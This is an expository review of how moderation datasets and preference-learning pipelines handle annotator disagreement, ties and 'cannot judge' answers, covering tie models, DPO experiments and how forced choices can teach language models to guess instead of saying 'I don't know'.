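Another way to label comments is to record the share of annotators who chose each answer. Civil Comments, a dataset of about 1.8 million reader comments from 2015 to 2017, gives each comment a toxicity score equal to the share of raters who called it toxic. This preserves disagreement that a majority vote would hide, but the score alone doesn't show how many raters were unsure.

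For example, suppose three of ten raters call a comment toxic, four call it acceptable and three are unsure. Counting the unsure raters in the total gives a toxicity score of 30%, the same as if seven raters had called the comment acceptable. Dropping them gives 3/7, or 43%, the same as if only the other seven had rated it, so neither score shows that three raters were unsure.

Wróbel and colleagues trained Polish moderation models to predict what share of annotators would put a text in each of five categories, such as hate or self-harm. More than 1,500 volunteers supplied over 60,000 ratings of 6,885 texts. The researchers wanted to avoid choosing a cut-off before training, so a text that 66% of annotators call hateful has a different target from one that all of them call hateful.

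Their main accuracy scores again depend on cut-offs. A text counts as truly hateful if at least 60% of annotators said so, but the model's prediction counts as "hateful" if it puts that share at 50% or more. A model that correctly predicts that 55% of annotators will call a text hateful is therefore marked wrong. Hate had the lowest F1 score of the five categories, at 0.67 for the larger model, compared with 0.88 for self-harm. The researchers attribute this to the subjectivity of hate speech, but the mismatched cut-offs would also lower the score in a category where annotators disagree about many texts.

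### Models that are sure where people are split

A platform that reviews the posts its model is least sure about might expect them to be the ones people disagree over. Yadav (2026) tested this in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, using 142,658 comments from Civil Comments. About 119,000 came from a sample weighted towards comments that had divided the raters, and about 25,000 from a random sample.

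The main model was an unnamed commercial product that returns probabilities instead of text and costs about $0.000025 per comment. Yadav asked it ten yes-or-no questions about each comment. One was whether the comment was toxic, six concerned types of toxicity such as threats and insults, and three concerned sarcasm, coded language and whether the comment targeted a person.

The answers gave two measures of uncertainty. The first used only the probability *p* that the comment was toxic:

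uncertainty = 1 − |2*p* − 1|.

This is 1 when *p* is 0.5 and falls to 0 when *p* is 0 or 1. The second measure, decomposition-spread, was the average entropy of the six answers about types of toxicity. It is high when the model is undecided on several of them.

Neither measure uses the raters' answers, so Yadav could test how well each one identified the quarter of comments on which raters disagreed most. The model's ordinary uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, and a correlation of −0.04 with disagreement. Decomposition-spread did much better, with an AUROC of 0.75 and a correlation of 0.60. The model gave the comment "Thank you for clearly demonstrating your lack of a functioning brain" a 0.96 probability of being toxic, though only 59% of raters had called it toxic.

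Yadav warns that a model can be more confident on posts that people disagree about, which would systematically hide those posts from reviewers. The figures support a weaker claim, because a correlation of −0.04 is close to zero. A platform that used confidence to choose posts for review would find disputed ones about as often as if it chose at random, and it would miss most of them unless it reviewed most of its posts.

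Much of the mismatch may come from poor calibration. On average, 49% of raters had called a comment toxic when the model gave it a probability of 0.97, and about 24% had when the model gave it 0.5. The model was therefore most certain roughly where raters were, on average, evenly split. Recalibration would move its greatest uncertainty towards those comments, but the study does not report how well the recalibrated model finds disagreement. On the random sample, recalibration reduced the average gap between the model's probability and the share of raters who called a comment toxic from 0.33 to 0.13, which is still sizeable.

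Other models did better without being asked any special questions. A simple classifier based on words and word pairs was trained only on majority labels from the same dataset, and its confidence identified disputed comments with an AUROC of 0.70. In a smaller comparison of 435 comments, Google's Perspective, a toxicity classifier trained on Civil Comments, reached 0.75, while the commercial model reached 0.56. A version of Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier, trained on different data reached 0.65.

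These results suggest that a model can learn where people disagree from definite labels, as long as the disputed cases stay in the training data. If raters are nearly evenly divided on a type of comment, the majority will call some examples toxic and others acceptable. A classifier that cannot tell these examples apart then learns a probability near 0.5.

Decomposition-spread made Perspective and Detoxify worse at finding disagreement, and the questions about sarcasm, coded language and personal targets were little better than guessing (AUROC 0.52). The AUROC for the six original questions also fell to 0.52 when Yadav tried them on 7,599 comments from a hate-speech dataset. A developer would need some record of human disagreement to know whether a given set of questions works.

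The study also compared the commercial model with 14 leading language models on 56 comments. Only one was significantly more accurate, but with so few comments the test could easily have missed real differences. The study reports only accuracy and calibration for these 14 models, so it does not show whether stronger models are better at recognising contested posts.

### Disputed posts and expensive mistakes

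Finding disputed comments is different from finding comments on which an automatic decision would carry a high expected penalty. Yadav set penalties of 5 for leaving up a toxic comment, 1 for removing an acceptable one, and 0.5 for sending any comment to a person. Let *p* now be the share of raters who call a comment toxic, treated as the probability that it is toxic. The expected penalty is then 5*p* for leaving the comment up and 1 − *p* for removing it. These are equal at *p* = 1/6, so the better automatic action is to leave the comment up below that point and remove it above.

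This is Chow's rule with different penalties for the two kinds of error. Escalation saves money only if

min(5*p*, 1 − *p*) > 0.5,

which is true for *p* between 0.1 and 0.5. The saving is greatest at *p* = 1/6, where either automatic action costs 0.83. If raters are evenly split, removal costs 0.5, the same as asking a person, so escalating the most disputed comments saves nothing.

Yadav compared several ways of choosing which comments to escalate. The table gives the average cost across different amounts of human review.

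| Comments escalated first | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Best possible choice | 0.417 |
| Model's original probability closest to 0.5 | 0.504 |
| Recalibrated probability closest to the cost threshold of 1/6 | 0.504 |
| Highest decomposition-spread | 0.542 |
| Random choice | 0.546 |
| Recalibrated probability closest to 0.5 | 0.554 |

The ranking is now reversed, with the model's ordinary uncertainty reducing costs even though it could not find disputed comments, and decomposition-spread doing hardly better than chance. But the ordinary measure succeeds partly by luck. The model overstates toxicity, so its score of 0.5 corresponds to about 24% of raters calling a comment toxic, which is near the cost threshold of 17%. Yadav recommends that developers who have calibrated probabilities calculate the expected cost directly instead of relying on this coincidence.

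Ordinary uncertainty did better in 12 of 15 combinations of error penalties, including every one that penalized leaving up a toxic comment at least three times as heavily as removing an acceptable one. Decomposition-spread did better when the penalty was only twice as heavy, which moves the threshold closer to an even split.

The calculation assumes that a reviewer settles every escalated comment for a fixed price. Yadav describes this as a transfer of authority to the reviewer, who may not be recovering any objective truth. This is a reasonable model of a binding decision, but it omits one reason a platform might review posts that divide opinion. If half the public finds a joke acceptable, the platform may want an accountable person to decide, even if it estimates that automatic removal would cost no more.

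### Predicting disagreement directly

Developers can also train a model to predict how much raters disagree. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz, 2024) used Civil Comments entries with at least ten ratings. Its network predicted both the majority label and a disagreement score, which was 0 when raters were unanimous and 1 when they split evenly.

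The system also uses conformal prediction, which relies on held-out labelled cases to choose how many answers the model must offer. At the 90% setting, the set of answers should contain the recorded label at least 90% of the time. When the set contains both "toxic" and "not toxic", the model in effect abstains, and the comment goes to a moderator. Comments also go to a moderator if the upper end of the predicted range for disagreement exceeds a limit the moderators choose.

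Conformal prediction's guarantee applies to the recorded label, which here is a majority vote. If six raters call a comment toxic and five do not, "toxic" counts as the correct answer. It can therefore control how often the model misses the majority label, but it does not show whether that label should have been treated as settled.

Predicting both quantities together brought small gains. The F1 score for toxicity rose from 71.6 to at most 72.5. The classifier would have mislabeled about 41% of the comments that the basic version flagged because it could not choose a label. In the best joint version, this share was about one percentage point higher.

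The disagreement predictor was better at finding disputed comments. In the simpler versions, its flags had a correlation of about 0.46 with actual disagreement, compared with about 0.28 for flags based on the classifier's own uncertainty. But when Villate-Castillo and colleagues set most of these versions to catch 85% of the ambiguous comments, those versions also needlessly flagged 55% to 65% of the others. A more elaborate version caught 95% while flagging about 40% of the others, although its flags followed the degree of disagreement less closely.

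*Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar system for volunteer moderators on Reddit. Moderation logs usually contain one decision per post, so a model cannot learn directly from cases on which moderators disagreed. The system instead learns how each moderator tends to rule, predicts how everyone on the team would rule on a new post, and recommends a panel vote if it expects them to disagree.

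The researchers simulated panels using 107,620 social media comments with five toxicity ratings each. They tried two main ways of choosing which comments to send to a panel. One picked comments on which the model predicted disagreement among raters. The other picked comments on which the first rater's decision differed from the majority decision the model predicted. The second method made decisions almost as consistent as sending every comment to a panel, but sent only about 30% of them. Choosing by predicted disagreement found more disputes than random choice, but did not make the final decisions more consistent.

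A small calculation shows why. Suppose five raters split four to one on a comment. A randomly chosen rater agrees with the majority 80% of the time, and the majority vote of three of the five always does, because at most one of the three can be the dissenter. If the split is three to two, one rater agrees with the majority 60% of the time and a panel of three 70% of the time. The panel helps half as much on the more disputed comment. As in Yadav's study, the best cases to escalate depend on whether the aim is to find disputes or to improve the final decisions.

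The task was harder in a second experiment, where 34 paid online workers applied a real Reddit rule against rudeness. With only one label per training comment, the model was 62% accurate at predicting whether other workers would disagree, about the same as the workers themselves. The system now had to send 60% of comments to a panel to match the consistency of reviewing every comment.

### Does an uncertain class only move the threshold?

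A platform must eventually leave a post up or take it down. One could therefore argue that an uncertain class is only an indirect way of choosing how strict to be, and that developers might as well train on two classes and adjust the threshold. The two versions of Llama Guard from the first NVIDIA study give this argument some support. In the table, AUPRC measures how well a model ranks unsafe texts above safe ones, while F1 depends on the threshold.

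| Test set | AUPRC, defensive | AUPRC, permissive | F1, defensive | F1, permissive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's own | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.844 | 0.847 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| ToxicChat | 0.699 | 0.703 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The mapping hardly affected the ranking but changed the decisions considerably, and which version did better depended on the test. The lung-nodule models tested in Shanghai showed the same pattern when their developers relabelled the middle-rated nodules. If the only choices are to keep or remove a post, a developer might get much the same result by training one model and adjusting its threshold for each product.

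However, the comparison is weak evidence about the uncertain cases. They made up only 148 of the 1,199 texts in NVIDIA's test set, so AUPRC depends mainly on texts with a definite label. Two models can also have the same AUPRC while ranking the texts differently. Moving a threshold affects every text near it, whereas changing how "Needs Caution" is mapped affects only texts that resemble those examples, wherever they rank.

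The argument also fails once a third action is available. With Yadav's costs, the model should leave a comment up when the predicted probability is below 0.1, remove it when the probability is above 0.5, and ask a person in between. Applying these thresholds requires calibrated probabilities but not a separate uncertain class. But if every doubtful training example is marked "safe", the model will give such texts probabilities that are too low, possibly below 0.1.

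The platform also cannot tell from a probability why a post is doubtful. A post could have a probability of 0.4 because context is missing, because the policy does not cover it, or because people with different values disagree about it. A reviewer may resolve missing context by reading the rest of the conversation, but may only add another opinion to a disagreement over values. An uncertain class is more useful than a threshold if it records these reasons, which a single "Needs Caution" label does not.

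### What moderators do when they are unsure

Most of these datasets come from people who were not moderating content. Civil Comments raters gave their impression of a comment, and their ratings had no effect on it. Koshy and colleagues note that the toxicity survey used in their simulations never clearly defined toxicity, which may have inflated disagreement. NVIDIA's 12 annotators were closer to professional moderators, with a written policy, regular training and supervisors who answered questions and audited their work. Their "Needs Caution" labels may therefore mark cases that remained unclear after guidance, whereas explaining the rule might resolve a casual rater's doubt.

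Trained moderators still disagree. Koshy and colleagues cite a study in which two moderators reviewing the same Reddit comments reached different decisions 23% of the time. Moderators' judgments also differed from the original decision on the live site in 28% of cases in that study and 26% in another. The log had recorded each original decision as a definite label.

It is harder to find out how often moderators decline to decide. None of these studies uses a large platform's records of skipped or escalated posts. The best evidence comes from Koshy and colleagues' interviews with eight Reddit moderators. Five said they had asked a colleague for a second opinion, usually in a separate chat. In one community, two moderators had to approve certain removals. A log that stores only the final action doesn't record a moderator's doubt if they discuss the case in a private chat before removing the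 post. If they leave the post for someone else, the log records only the colleague who made the decision.

Six moderators later tried the panel system on real cases, and all of them started panels when they were unsure. One hesitated over a comment that called another user a Marxist, because some people would take it as an insult and others would not. The system recorded a provisional vote with the request for a panel, so the record showed both how the moderator leaned and that they were unsure.

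But the model's predictions also gave moderators a reason not to ask for help. Four said they sometimes decided against a panel because the model's prediction matched their own view. One said that if they were unsure and the model's confidence seemed high, they would probably follow its prediction. The log would then record the model's answer as a moderator's decision, and a model retrained on that log would learn from the earlier model's prediction as if it were human judgment.

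## What happens to ties and "unsure" answers in preference data?

When annotators compare two responses for a reward model and can't choose, they may think the two are equally good or equally bad, or they may not know which is right. In the datasets below, these answers are often merged, deleted or never allowed.

### What annotators may say

Suppose a user asks for the safe dose of a rare drug, and a chatbot drafts two replies. An annotator can label them "both good" if both are right and either will serve the user, or "both bad" if both are wrong and the user would be better off with "I don't know". The label "equal" covers both cases because it means only that neither reply is better. An annotator who doesn't know the dose can't judge the replies, and one of them may be dangerous.

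*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset that NVIDIA released for training reward models. Annotators had to call one response slightly better, better or much better than the other. The researchers left out an "equally good" option to prevent noncommittal answers and make annotators look closely at small differences. Annotators could mark "Neither response is valid" if both were too bad for a comparison to be useful, and they could skip tasks they could not rate. The training data contains neither these marks nor the skips.

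The researchers scored each judgment from −3 to 3, with no zero. Most pairs had three to five annotators, and the researchers averaged the three most similar scores and rounded to a whole number. They dropped 10% of pairs because even those three scores were more than two points apart, and another 22% because the average rounded to zero. That left 7,118 pairs, about 70% of the total.

This filter does not reliably catch forced guesses. Suppose every annotator is indifferent and picks one of the two "slightly better" options at random. Because the pipeline uses the three most similar scores, the pair enters the data with a definite label whenever at least three annotators agree. This happens 25% of the time with three annotators, 62.5% with four, and always with five, since at least three of the five must match.

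Wang, Bukharin and colleagues argue for forcing annotators to choose. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still preferred one overall in 45.5% of cases, which an "equal" option might have hidden. But random guessing would produce an overall preference in at least a quarter of such cases, so the figure overstates how often annotators saw a real difference. The filters also raised agreement (kappa) from 0.489 to 0.878, but much of that rise is automatic because the filters removed conflicting judgments.

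Meta's annotators for Llama 2 also had to pick a response, and the weakest rating they could give their choice was "negligibly better/ unsure". That label covers both a tiny preference and an inability to judge. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that annotators for Llama 3 had four levels, from "significantly better" to "marginally better". Meta trained on the top two and discarded the rest.

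Some newer projects allow ties but still discard them or merge them with other answers. *ZooWork-ShopRanker* (2026) presents an open model that ranks products in online shops. For its benchmark, AI judges compared pairs of products and could declare ties. The researchers discarded 12,350 of the 23,000 pairs because the judges unanimously declared a tie, and only 139 because judges named different winners. They sorted the remaining pairs into tiers by how many judges had named a winner. Ranking systems scored 20 to 26 points lower on the bronze tier, which has the weakest labels, than on the gold tier. A developer who sees only the winner of each pair would miss that difference.

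In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators checked model outputs using a form that has a separate "Tie" option but puts "Both bad / cannot judge" in a single option. The table compares these forms with the robot and Atari study by Christiano and colleagues.

| Form | Equally good | Both bad | Cannot judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | "equal", kept as a 50/50 target | no separate option | "cannot compare", dropped |
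| *HelpSteer2-Preference* | must choose | "Neither response is valid", dropped | skip, leaves no label |
| Llama 2 | "negligibly better/ unsure" | no separate option | "negligibly better/ unsure" |
| *ZooWork-ShopRanker* (AI judges) | tie, dropped if unanimous | no separate option | no separate option |
| *Selective Context Preference Optimization* | "Tie" | "Both bad / cannot judge" | "Both bad / cannot judge" |

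### Two models of a tie

The standard reward model's formula for predicting choices is called the Bradley-Terry model. An equivalent form gives each response a strength λ, the exponential of its score *r*. The chance that response 1 beats response 2 is then

λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂).

In the Bradley-Terry model, a response with strength 2 has a two-thirds chance of beating one with strength 1. The model assigns no probability to ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes two older extensions that allow ties.

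Rao and Kupper proposed the first in 1967. They assumed that a judge notices a difference only if it exceeds some threshold, and otherwise declares a tie. The chance that response 1 wins is then

λ₁ / (λ₁ + νλ₂),

where ν is at least 1 and grows with the threshold. Swapping the two strengths gives the chance that response 2 wins, and the remaining probability goes to ties.

Davidson's 1970 model starts from a different requirement, that the ratio of wins to losses must always equal the ratio of the strengths. The chance that response 1 wins is

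λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + 2ν√(λ₁λ₂)),

and the chance of a tie is 2ν√(λ₁λ₂) divided by the same sum. Here ν starts at 0, which rules out ties.

The table applies both models to strengths of 2 and 1. The Rao-Kupper parameter is 1.5, and the Davidson parameter is set to give the same share of ties.

| | Rao-Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger response wins | 57.1% | 54.8% |
| Weaker response wins | 25.0% | 27.4% |
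| Tie | 17.9% | 17.9% |
| Estimated strength ratio if ties are dropped | 2.29 | 2.00 |
| Estimated strength ratio if ties are split evenly | 1.95 | 1.75 |

Dropping ties exaggerates the difference between two options under the Rao-Kupper model but not under Davidson's. If the true ratio of their strengths is ρ and the tie threshold is ν, the Rao-Kupper estimate after dropping ties is ρ(1 + νρ)/(ρ + ν). As ν rises, this approaches ρ², which doubles the gap between the two scores on a log scale. Unanimity filters exaggerate the odds in much the same way.

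Forcing a choice can have the opposite effect. In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) assume that annotators follow the Rao-Kupper model and flip a coin when they must break a tie. They prove that a Bradley-Terry model trained on those choices underestimates the gap in scores. In the example, the estimated ratio falls from 2 to 1.95. But annotators might instead choose the answer that seems slightly better to them. In the Rao-Kupper model, this is equivalent to lowering the threshold to zero, and the estimated ratio is exactly 2.

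Data on human ties do not yet show which model of ties is right. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), which studies how many votes it takes to rank language models, found a correlation of −0.575 between the share of ties and the estimated margin between two of them. Ties were more common when the margin was smaller, as both models of ties predict. Researchers could test which is right by showing similar annotators the same pairs with and without a tie option. Under Davidson's model, the ratio of wins to losses should stay the same when the tie option is added.

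### How much a forced choice on a close pair is worth

Evidence from Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a dataset of more than 160,000 forced choices between chatbot responses, suggests that many choices on close pairs are little better than random. *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) trained ten reward models on the dataset and averaged the score gap between the chosen and rejected response in each pair. In one pair with a gap near zero, a user asks for help with a running routine. One response asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program they want.

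The researchers ranked the pairs by this gap and trained a new reward model on each tenth of the data. Models trained on pairs between the 20th and 40th percentiles, where the gap was around zero, were right on about half of the validation pairs. Those trained on the lowest fifth did worse than chance. On separate validation pairs, the human labels matched GPT-4's choices for 54% of the group with gaps closest to zero and 96% of the group with the largest gaps.

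The method partly guarantees this pattern, because it classes pairs as close when ten reward models fail to find a consistent preference in the same labels. A careful annotator may have seen a difference that the models missed. In *From Individual to Common* (2026), language models trained on subtly different pairs did better than those trained on pairs with obvious quality gaps. The study also found that preferences shared by several judges were an especially efficient training signal. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report that hard pairs can destabilise preference training but still help when developers use them as ordinary examples to imitate. A small difference in quality is therefore a poor reason on its own to discard a pair.

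### Experiments that train on ties

#### Translations with almost equal scores

Chen, Yang and colleagues studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO scores a response by how much more likely the trained model is to produce it than the original model. Llama 3's developers used DPO and said they "discard samples with similar responses", in a passage quoted by Chen and colleagues.

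The researchers identified ties from computed scores, without anyone labeling a pair as tied. For translation, they had a language model produce 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. They used the best and worst translations as a clear pair and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair. For a summarization task, they treated the pair with the smallest DPO score gap for each prompt as a tie.

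Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the marginally better response labelled as the winner, made translations and summaries worse. Labelling them as ties and using the Rao-Kupper or Davidson formula matched the quality of training on clear pairs alone and kept the trained model closer to the original. A later version with the same title (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also reports improvements over DPO in translation and mathematical reasoning.

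In a test more relevant to abstention, the researchers checked whether each trained model's score gaps could separate clear pairs from ties in new data. These are the results with the Rao-Kupper rule at the setting that worked best.

| Training | Clear pairs recognised | Tied pairs recognised |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs, all labelled as wins | 72.0% | 62.1% |
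| Rao-Kupper version, ties labelled as ties | 74.5% | 71.7% |

Training only on clear pairs produced a model that was confident about nearly everything. It gave most tied pairs a preference probability close to 0 or 1. Its score gaps on tied pairs had a standard deviation of 13.2, and even a gap of 5 implies more than 99% confidence. Dividing every score by a constant would not have fixed this, because the gaps varied about as much on clear pairs (12.0). In the Rao-Kupper version, the standard deviation was 1.3 on tied pairs and 4.3 on clear ones. Most of the improvement in recognising ties came from putting the tied pairs back into the training data, even when they were labelled with a definite preference.

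#### Ties from AI judges

Liu, Ge and Zhu wanted ties labeled by humans but found them scarce and expensive to collect, so they asked two language models whether the responses in each HH-RLHF pair were equally good. Llama 3 marked 847 pairs as ties, and Qwen2 marked 3,553. The share of ties evidently depends a great deal on the judge, even for the same pairs and question.

They then compared DPO with a version that used the Rao-Kupper formula for ties, on training sets with different shares of tied pairs. The tie-aware version won more often as the share rose, and won well over half of the comparisons when every pair was a tie. We can learn little about ordinary data from that last setting, since ties made up at most about 2% of the full dataset. It also handicapped plain DPO, which had to learn from forced labels on pairs the AI judge considered equal.

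A second experiment, by Liu, Ge and Zhu, tested a way to correct for forced choices without recorded ties. They estimated how much random choices would have shrunk each score gap and adjusted training to compensate. In a small model, accuracy on test preferences rose from 53.3% to 60.4% at the best setting. In a larger model, the corrected version beat ordinary DPO in 55.8% of decided comparisons when Llama judged and 53.7% when Qwen judged. The gains in response quality are modest, and the correction cannot identify which annotators chose at random on which pairs.

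#### Varying the share of ties

Liu, Pan and colleagues kept the ordinary reward model but gave it a target of 0.5 for ties, as Christiano and colleagues had. They used a large reward model to supply the labels, then trained two smaller models, based on Llama and Gemma, on 32,768 pairs each, varying the share of ties. They measured accuracy on similar pairs and on RewardBench, a separate benchmark. They also measured cross-entropy loss, which compares a model's probabilities with those of the large reward model and heavily penalizes misplaced confidence.

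| Share of ties | Llama: similar pairs | Llama: RewardBench | Llama: loss | Gemma: similar pairs | Gemma: RewardBench | Gemma: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2% | 76.6% | 1.04 | 93.6% | 83.2% | 6.48 |
| 25% | 93.4% | 76.7% | 0.33 | 94.7% | 84.9% | 0.60 |
| 50% | 93.4% | 75.5% | 0.42 | 95.3% | 82.8% | 0.58 |
| 75% | 92.7% | 77.5% | 0.53 | 95.2% | 82.4% | 0.61 |
| 100% | 34.3% | 44.2% | 0.69 | 48.1% | 49.3% | 0.69 |

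Ties raised accuracy on similar pairs by one or two points at most, and the results on RewardBench were mixed. The loss changed far more. Models trained without ties had a loss above 0.69, which is what a model would get by giving every pair a probability of 50%. They usually picked the right response, but their probabilities were much too extreme. Replacing a quarter of the pairs with ties removed most of the excess loss.

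Another experiment in the study suggests that a model can also learn which pairs are close without recorded ties. Liu, Pan and colleagues drew forced choices at random according to the large model's probabilities, so a pair with a 60% preference got the corresponding label 60% of the time. The Llama-based model's loss was 0.574 with these labels, compared with 0.571 when it trained on the exact probabilities. The model therefore learned almost the same probabilities from noisy labels on close pairs. This matches the earlier finding from content moderation that a classifier can learn from definite labels where people disagree, if the disputed cases stay in the data.

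The researchers argue that a reward model need not predict how often people will declare a tie, because it is meant to capture the general direction of their preferences. That is reasonable if the scores are only used to rank responses. If a developer also uses small score gaps to decide which pairs to send to a person, the probability of a tie matters too.

#### Small judges that may stay silent

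*When Labelers Stay Silent*, a paper from the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, reports that small AI models that could declare ties produced better training data than large AI models or human experts who had to pick a winner. The researchers conclude that respecting the limits of what a labeler can distinguish matters more than using a more capable one.

Only the AI labelers could abstain, and the human experts made forced choices. The result therefore does not show how well human experts would have done with the option to abstain. The methods compared differ in both the labeler and the treatment of ties, so the advantage may not come from abstention alone. To isolate that effect, the same experts would have to label the same pairs with and without a tie option.

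The method also treats silence as a tie and then sorts ties into "both good" and "both bad". Most datasets lack this distinction, but the method has no category for labelers who don't know whether the responses are good.

### What a reward score leaves out

All these experiments concern how well models choose between responses, and better choices do not by themselves teach a model when to abstain. If a reward model gives two responses equal scores, it predicts only that people will choose each one half the time. Saravanan, Salla and Kota point out in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that disagreement in forced choices can reflect lasting differences between people, momentary randomness or answers that the form did not allow. They prove that anonymous choices reveal the average direction of preference. But an even split could come from two firmly opposed camps or from annotators who could not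 tell which response was better. *Diverging Preferences* (2025) found that standard reward models do not account for disagreement between annotators.

Comparisons also cannot show whether both responses are good or both are bad. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) notes that adding the same constant to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. If two wrong drug doses both score 1, adding 5 to every score would raise them both to 6 and fit the data equally well. Knowing that the doses tie does not help a language model decide whether to give either one. Comparing each dose with "I don't know" would help, because it shows whether people prefer that answer to none.

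Dropping pairs also leaves gaps in the training data. Pukdee and colleagues show that Bradley-Terry training fits the preferences in the pairs that people compared, weighted by how often each pair appears. If nobody compared a pair, the data contain no direct preference to fit. Other comparisons may still connect the two responses, for example if annotators compared each of them with a third. If no comparisons connect them, the reward model extrapolates, as a classifier does on cases that every expert refuses.

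### Answers that annotators cannot check

The two tie models assume that ties become rarer as the difference in quality grows. This assumption suits judgments of style, where a large difference is easy to see. It fails when one response gives the right drug dose, the other gives a dangerous one, and the annotator doesn't know which is which. The annotator cannot choose, even though the responses differ greatly in quality.

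A tie model would treat such a refusal as evidence that the two responses are about equally strong. Chen and colleagues set the Rao-Kupper parameter to 3, so that equally strong responses tie half the time. At that setting, a response 20 times as strong as its rival would tie with it only 11% of the time. If annotators declined to judge half of the pairs with conflicting doses, and the pipeline recorded these refusals as ties, the model would rate the doses as about equally good. Dropping the pairs would at least avoid this error.

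Annotators who do choose may not have a firm basis for their choice. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped annotators' recorded preferences, and the annotators did not notice. Reward models trained on unstable labels of this kind showed no visible change in the standard metrics. The experiment tested whether people notice a change to their own choice, not whether they can check an answer. But it shows that neither an annotator's acceptance of a label nor a reward model's usual test scores can prove that the label reflects a considered judgment.

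NVIDIA's guidelines tell annotators to search the internet when they are unsure whether a response is correct. This should turn some refusals into informed labels. Searching helps less when the answer takes specialist training to understand, or when the search takes longer than the task allows. In those cases, if the form has no "cannot judge" option, the annotator has to skip the task or guess from appearances.

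### When scores reward guessing

Those guesses can change how willing a language model is to admit ignorance. Let *c* be the score of a correct answer, *w* the score of a wrong one and *h* the score of "I don't know". If a language model's answer is right with probability *p*, answering earns *pc* + (1 − *p*)*w* on average. Answering therefore scores at least as well as "I don't know" when

*p* ≥ (*h* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*).

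This is a version of Chow's rule in which the annotators' preferences set the penalties. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one response to the other. Suppose annotators who can check the facts prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer 90% of the time, and prefer a correct answer to "I don't know" equally often. Both gaps are about 2.2, so the language model should answer when it is at least 50% sure.

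Suppose that half the annotators cannot check the facts. When forced to choose, they pick the confident answer over "I don't know" 70% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. Across all annotators, "I don't know" now beats a wrong answer only 60% of the time and loses to a correct one 80% of the time. The gaps become 0.41 and 1.39, and the threshold falls to 23%. Training would reward the language model for answering even when its answer has a 75% chance of being wrong.

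| Annotators who cannot check the facts | "I don't know" beats a wrong answer | A correct answer beats "I don't know" | Confidence needed to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced to choose | 60% | 80% | 23% |
| Say "cannot judge", and the pipeline drops it | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Say "cannot judge", and the pipeline counts a tie as 50/50 | 70% | 70% | 50% |

In this example, deleting the refusals does less harm than preventing them. Counting them as ties also leaves the threshold at 50%, but only because the other two preference rates happen to be equal. It makes the score gaps much smaller, too. The calculation assumes that the reward model can distinguish right answers from wrong ones and that training only maximises the average score. In practice, developers usually also penalise a language model for moving too far from its original behaviour.

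Whether real preference data penalises hedging therefore depends on which comparisons people make and what they can check. *HelpSteer2-Preference* tells annotators to prefer the response that expresses uncertainty when a question has no definite answer, and the one that pushes back when a question rests on a false premise. Its guidelines are less clear about questions that have an answer the model does not know. They rank correct answers above incorrect ones and complete answers above incomplete ones, so an annotator could reasonably hesitate between a complete but wrong answer and "I don't know". An annotator who does not recognise the error has even less reason to choose "I don't know".

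Two examples from HH-RLHF show that reward models can score a response without an answer far above or far below the alternative. When a user asked for a singer's home address, the human label favoured a reply that refused on legal and ethical grounds, and the ten reward models scored that reply higher by an average of 9.2 points. When another user asked how to study efficiently for a test, the human label favoured "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of useful advice. The reward models scored the advice 5.9 points higher, and Wang, Zheng and colleagues classify the label as an error. The reply about the address is a policy refusal, and "That's a tough one" withholds help that the model could have given, so neither example shows how reward models treat an honest admission of ignorance.

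The researchers' remedy is to soften or reverse labels that the reward models strongly contradict. That would correct the label on the study question. But if the reward models have learned to favour fluent answers, it could also reverse the label of an expert who rightly preferred "I don't know" to a fluent mistake.

Ties could also be used to make reward models less sensitive to a confident tone. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a forum post based on a theoretical paper, proposes collecting ties and training on them so that a model relies less on features that merely accompany good answers. The proof depends on a stability assumption. To apply this to tone, annotators would compare a blunt answer with a hedged one that has the same content, and declare a tie if the difference in wording did not matter. Training on those ties would push the two scores together.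 However, when the evidence is doubtful, the hedged answer is more accurate, and an annotator who cannot check the facts would not know which pairs deserve a tie.

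## Do language models abstain less when their training data lack "I don't know"?

A language model can lose the habit of abstaining even if nobody compares its responses with each other. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it to reproduce example responses. If every example answers its question, the model learns to try to answer any question. Many developers then use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program gives the model a reward of 1 if its final answer matches a known solution and 0 otherwise. Developers normally leave out unanswerable questions because the method needs known solutions. "I don't know" then always earns 0, while a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average.

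### Missing knowledge and missing information

A model may be unable to answer a question because it lacks a fact that other people know, or because the question doesn't give enough information for anyone to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. A better-informed model should answer this question correctly. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, use a maths problem that defines *x* and asks for *x*² + *y* without saying what *y* is, so no model or mathematician can solve it.

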